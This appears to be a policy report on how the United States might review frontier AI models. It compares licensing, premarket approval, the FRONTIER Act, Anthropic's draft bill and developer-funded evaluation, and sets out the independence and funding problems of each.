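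Those people would see the developer's most valuable secrets, and each extra person with access is another target for spies. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk but waste some of their knowledge of each company. The arrangement is also hard to extend to companies abroad or to developers the government does not know about. It does avoid the worst feature of the system at Boeing, because the evaluators would not be on the developer's payroll.

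The broadest alternative is to license the developer, as governments license banks, and let a licensed company release models without seeking approval for each one. The number of releases then hardly affects the agency's workload. Some proposals in Congress also focus on the developer, but without requiring a licence. In September 2026 senators were debating a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Members of both parties support bills that would make developers set up a risk management framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

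Anthropic has offered Congress a more detailed version. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each large developer and its models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent serious risk. The government could then block a model only if it could foresee an imminent disaster, defined as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model.

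Such a system would easily keep pace, because releases would go ahead unless the government stopped them. But unlike premarket approval, it would require the government to prove that a model is dangerous, and tests often cannot settle that question. A company that the law would regulate proposed it, which is a reason to examine the details closely, but the bill would also give the government a clear power it now lacks.

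Supervising a company well also takes many people. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of US bank examiners at more than 60,000, though the statistics they cite may include people who work for banks. Bank regulators receive hundreds of figures from each large bank every quarter, and no such reports exist for AI developers. A licensed company may still release a bad model, just as a reputable aircraft maker produced the 737 MAX. Officials would hesitate to revoke the licence of a developer whose models run in thousands of businesses, because closing it would hurt so many customers, and the developer would know that.

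A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would combine company licensing with approval of individual models. Companies would need authorization from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Each model would also need approval before deployment. This gives the government the most control, but the department would have to both supervise the companies and work through the queue of models. The bill was still in committee in November.

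### Should releases wait for reviewers?

Opponents of premarket approval think that even a well-staffed agency would do more harm than good. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that developers build models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to approve a new aircraft. Castro argues that delay and legal costs would discourage American companies from experimenting, while foreign companies would keep experimenting and Americans could still download their open models.

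The aircraft comparison exaggerates the likely delay, because nobody is proposing a review of several years, and the total for a new airliner includes the time the manufacturer needs to build and fly it. The point about rivals is stronger, but it depends on the length of the review. If American companies are several months ahead of foreign ones, a 30-day review would use up part of that lead and a twelve-month review would probably use up all of it. Reviews would also delay benefits, such as better medical software or tools that find security flaws before criminals do. Economists have tried to measure these losses for drugs, but nobody has measured them for AI.

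Castro also fears that officials would use approvals to reward friends and punish critics. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, in which the power to delay the company's products would have given the government enormous leverage. He prefers a better-funded CAISI that works with developers voluntarily. But Claude Fable 5 was suspended under a voluntary system a month after he wrote, so the lack of a formal approval power did not protect the company.

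Londoño (2026), another opponent of approval, draws a different conclusion from that episode. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, he argues that informal vetting can be worse than an FDA for AI. Besides the secrecy over Fable 5, he cites the launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI reportedly delayed at the White House's request. An agency set up by Congress would have to give reasons, accept criticism and allow appeals. Instead of FDA-style approval, he wants Congress to write narrow rules that cover only serious risks.

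His evidence supports the complaint about unpredictability better than his claim that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had not refused. It said it had tested Fable 5 with officials and been assured that the model was safe, and the government suspended it anyway. A suspension after release is also more disruptive than a delay before it, because customers already depend on the model. A fixed 30-day clock would have kept Fable 5 off the market for longer than the 18-day suspension did, but businesses could have planned for it. The clock would not have prevented the suspension, however, unless the law also stopped the government from using export controls to overrule its own reviewers.

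Supporters of approval reply that developers choose how often to release models. Drug companies plan their launches around FDA review, and AI developers could do the same. Developers would then release less often, because a company that had to wait 90 days for each review would combine small updates into larger ones. If each of the three leading American developers submitted two models a year, the agency would have one or two under review at a time, on average.

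Developers themselves have said they could go more slowly. The Progressive reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry in September 2026 to slow the advance of its most capable models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman backed him. OpenAI has since said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. A company that slows down voluntarily risks being overtaken by rivals, and a common rule would remove much of that risk among American companies. The argument about competition therefore supports a shared domestic review, although it counts against one that foreign companies can ignore.

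*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues on moral grounds that frontier AI needs licences and independent tests before deployment. Its reasoning is that the law usually lets companies take risks because they can compensate the victims, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe afterwards. The article also reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 per cent of it in contracts the company cannot cancel. Commitments that large give a company a strong reason to keep releasing products, so it may find it hard to slow down on its own.

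In a September poll, 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The advocacy group Irreplaceable has begun a campaign to halt all frontier development and give Congress time to write a law. Members of Congress have proposed measures including continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, but had reached no consensus by early December.

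Delaying releases would not by itself slow the development of new models. Companies could keep training better models and using them internally, including to build the next generation, while the public waited for older versions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A long review before release could even increase some risks, because only their developers would be able to see the most capable models for longer.

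## If AI developers paid for their own review, could it stay independent?

AI developers could easily afford to pay for their own review, but keeping it independent would be harder. The review would be independent only if developers could not choose their reviewer, withhold access to their models or settle the reviewer's goals in private. No current proposal for developer-funded review clearly prevents all three. The FDA's record supports some useful rules, but the FDA collects fees on hundreds of drugs, while an AI agency would depend on about five companies.

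### What each developer would owe

Budget estimates for a testing body range from IFP's $84 million a year to about $270 million for an office that reviews 60 models a year for twelve months each. Third Way's estimate is a minimum of $100 million.

Suppose five developers split the cost of review equally. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are the obvious candidates, since the Associated Press lists their leaders among those who signed a voluntary AI accord with President Trump in September. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, provides a cautious basis for estimating what they can afford. It calls a developer "very large" if over three years it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company that only just qualified would have average revenue of about $1.67 billion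 a year.

| Yearly budget | Share for each of five developers | Share of revenue at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $84 million | $16.8 million | 1.0% |
| $100 million | $20 million | 1.2% |
| $270 million | $54 million | 3.2% |

These percentages are for the poorest company that could qualify. Anthropic's computing commitments alone average about $52 billion a year over the next decade, nearly a thousand times the largest share in the table. A $100 million budget spread over 20 releases a year comes to $5 million a release, close to the $4.6 million a drug company pays to apply for approval.

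### Five payers and one pool of experts

The FDA expected to collect 2,815 program fees in fiscal 2026. It charges at most five per approved application, so the fees would come from at least 563 applications. The maker of one drug could owe at most about $2.2 million in program fees, or 0.14 per cent of the FDA's fee target. If five AI developers split an agency's fees equally, each would supply 20 per cent.

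If one of the five developers stopped paying, a centre with 185 staff would lose the money for 37 of them. A company could leave a voluntary scheme at any time. Even if the law made the fee compulsory, a company could sue, pay late or lobby Congress to cut the centre's budget, and officials would know that before they upset it. A reserve like the FDA's, which covers 10 to 14 weeks of spending, would give limited protection. Each developer's share would be a fifth of the annual budget, or 10.4 weeks of spending, so the reserve would cover one developer's refusal for about a year, or two for about six months.

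The nuclear industry is a closer comparison. Each of the 95 operating power reactors pays about 0.7 per cent of the fees that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must collect, so a company with 20 reactors would pay about 14 per cent. A regulator can evidently fund itself with fairly concentrated fees when the law sets them, though this does not show that it treats its largest payers as strictly as the rest.

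Developers also employ many of the people the agency would need. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*) that anyone with enough expertise has probably come into contact with the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's AI law, for example, had 18 writers and advisers, one of whom now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI.

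Drug reviewers often leave for industry too, but they have many companies to choose from, and at any given time they aren't reviewing applications from most of those companies. An AI evaluator's most likely future employers would be the same five companies whose models they were testing.

### Dependence without payment

Outside evaluators already depend on developers, even when they take no fee. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But according to NPR, it has disclosed that this free computing and its access to unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with the companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with them. It recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills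 it needs against possible bias.

Developers also decide how long evaluators get. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra but received four, so it cut back its tests. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

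These people have an interest in longer and better-protected evaluations, but SecureBio's dates are specific, and OpenAI could easily dispute them if they were wrong. The dates suggest that banning payment would not make evaluators independent. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model, and without access it cannot evaluate that model.

Paid arrangements can add a second conflict of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees'. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies, so Accenture would lose money if Anthropic's products lost customers. Its evaluators might still be strict. According to NPR, neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict.

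### How the proposals compare

The last row of the table describes an agency modelled on the FDA, which no current bill proposes in full.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Who can stop a model | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Each very large developer pays its own verifier | The developer, among licensed verifiers | The commerce secretary | Verifier reports an imminent danger within 72 hours, and an order takes effect at once |
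| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers pay evaluators, whatever the result | Probably the developer, among registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Evaluator reports within 72 hours, then the court decides |
| Body modelled on FINRA | The industry | No choice, since one body reviews every model | Not settled | Up to 30 days of review before release |
| Fee-funded agency | Developers, by formula | No choice, since the agency's staff review every model | The agency | A fixed deadline, such as 30 or 90 days |

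Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations. Each very large developer would have to hire one to report at least every six months on whether the developer's safety rules and safeguards were adequate. Commerce would receive the report at the same time as the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each released a major model about every two months since early 2025, so each would release about three between regular reports. If the verifier decided that a new model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have to send an extra report within seven days. But as Sexton points out, nobody would have to decide before a release whether the model should go out.

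The weakest part of this design is that developers can choose their own evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that disliked a rating could take its next security to another agency.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem. Large developers, a wider group than the very large ones, would also need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety rules. The bill bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars any payment that depends on the audit's results. It does not extend these bans to verifiers, but it would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on their conflicts of interest and sources of funding. Even if those rules banned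 payment by results, the main pressure on verifiers would remain, because a verifier with five clients paying equal fees loses a fifth of its income when one leaves.

Licensing gives verifiers a reason to be strict. Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and the developer had ignored its advice. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this system, argues that competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods and that the government could remove those whose work failed in practice. But somebody would have to notice a failure first, and if disasters are rare, a lenient verifier could go years without one. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless victims could prove wilful misconduct. And only a few dozen evaluation organisations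 exist worldwide, so officials might hesitate to revoke the licence of one that several developers used. The bill would at least require GAO to report every year on how many verifiers there were and how independent they seemed.

If a verifier found an imminent danger, the commerce secretary could suspend the model, including its use inside the company. A first order would last up to 45 days, almost as long as a typical model leads the field. The developer could get a hearing before the department but could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the developer could challenge it in federal court in Washington. Nobody in the government could use any other law to stop a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction might have prevented the export-control directive that took Claude Fable 5 off the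 market in June, but officials never published their reasons, so it is impossible to be sure.

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would need a judge's order before it could suspend a model. This protects companies better against arbitrary officials, which matters to a developer that lost 18 days of sales in June, but it also leaves a dangerous model on sale while the judge considers the evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Under both proposals, developers would pay the reviewers directly. Anthropic's draft would also bar payment that depends on the results, Business Today reports.

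If a single industry-funded body reviewed every developer, developers could not choose their reviewer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell a model in the United States. Days after Hassabis published the idea, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

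FINRA's rules require public members to outnumber industry members on its board. The Council's article, whose authors include former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute, warns that public members can develop conflicts of their own over time, and that a body holding unreleased models from every leading company would be a prime target for spies. A body that only some companies had joined would also have to keep them happy to stop them leaving. Making participation compulsory from the start would avoid that problem, but it would skip the trial period.

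A government agency could consult classified intelligence more easily than a private verifier could, and its reviewers would not need to win clients. Sexton objects that the White House could use such an agency against companies it disliked. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have given the government's testing centre $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from licensing verifiers, according to ArcaMax. The FRONTIER Act charges developers only a fee to cover the cost of registering them, which would not pay for any government testing.

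### State laws and the Senate

California, New York and Illinois already regulate frontier developers. Their laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53, which New York and Illinois used as a model, lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence. As passed in 2025, it required large developers to describe how they used outside assessors but not to hire any. Ziosi and the other Carnegie contributors say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

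Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state rules on outside audits of frontier developers. If Congress adopted weak rules on who may audit and who pays, states could not add stricter ones. This is one reason many Democrats resist overriding state laws.

The Senate has no agreed text. The most detailed published Senate bill, Mark Warner's, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Companies that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer could choose to pay unless officials set the fine much higher. The text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model by the dangerous tasks it can perform, so a small company's model could also qualify.

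In negotiations, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar also considered letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Government auditors would avoid the problem of reviewers paid by the developers, but neither the auditors' budget nor its source is public. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

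According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties but is still in committee, so somebody will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Trump has suggested he would not sign new AI rules.

### Rules the drug record supports

*An AI agency could pool its fees and set them by formula.* Because the FDA pools its fees, no drug company pays its own reviewers. An AI agency could copy the FDA's split, with 20 per cent of its money from release fees and 80 per cent from annual fees. With a budget of $100 million, five developers and 20 releases a year, it would charge $1 million per release and $16 million a year per developer. If the companies halved their releases, the agency would lose only a tenth of its income, so it would have little financial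 reason to want more models on the market.

Five developers would behave differently from hundreds of payers even if a formula set their fees. If one left, each of the others would owe 25 per cent more. That would give them a reason to oppose a company that refused to pay, but also a shared reason to ask Congress for a smaller agency. Each could easily work out what any change to the formula would cost it. Public money would reduce their leverage. If taxpayers covered half the budget, each developer would supply 10 per cent instead of 20, and the agency could keep its most important tests running through a dispute.

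Congress could also pay private verifiers from a pool funded by developers. The Commerce Department would assign a verifier to each company and change it every few years, so verifiers would not have to please the companies they review to get work. None of the proposals above includes this arrangement. Europe's medical device rules come slightly closer by requiring auditors to rotate, but manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier.

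One rule is to charge the fee whatever the result. This is the best-tested of these rules because the FDA's application fee follows it, and Anthropic's draft includes a version of it. But the FDA also has another protection, since a company cannot take its drug to a different American reviewer. Where AI developers can switch reviewers, the fee should at least not depend on how quickly or quietly a review ends. A verifier paid a fixed price earns more per hour by stopping early, while one paid by the hour may annoy its client by investigating further. A pooled fund could pay for extra testing without the developer's permission.

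*The agency should set its goals in public.* The FDA's private talks with the drug industry have produced goals that mostly measure speed. AI policy has begun in a similar way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on the government's model review framework before anyone outside had seen it. Five companies could easily meet officials together, or one could easily make a separate deal.

The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, because the Under Secretary would have to propose every regulation publicly, including the rules for licensing verifiers, and consider comments. The Council on Foreign Relations article would go further and bar industry money from paying for the writing of standards that define "safe" and "tested". Companies could fund shared testing equipment instead. Some discussion of dangerous capabilities would have to stay secret, but the deadlines, budgets and conflict-of-interest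 rules could be public.

Nobody has tested setting review goals in public, even for drugs, because the FDA still negotiates them with the industry in private. Its record shows what private talks tend to produce, but not whether public talks would lead to better reviews. Pooled fees have a long record, but only in industries with many more companies to pay them than frontier AI has.

Experience with drug review is a less useful guide to staffing. Fees could let an AI agency pay salaries closer to those in industry, which is one of the better arguments for them. Barring staff from joining a developer for a year or two after they leave the agency would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also make the job less attractive to people who have few other places to work.
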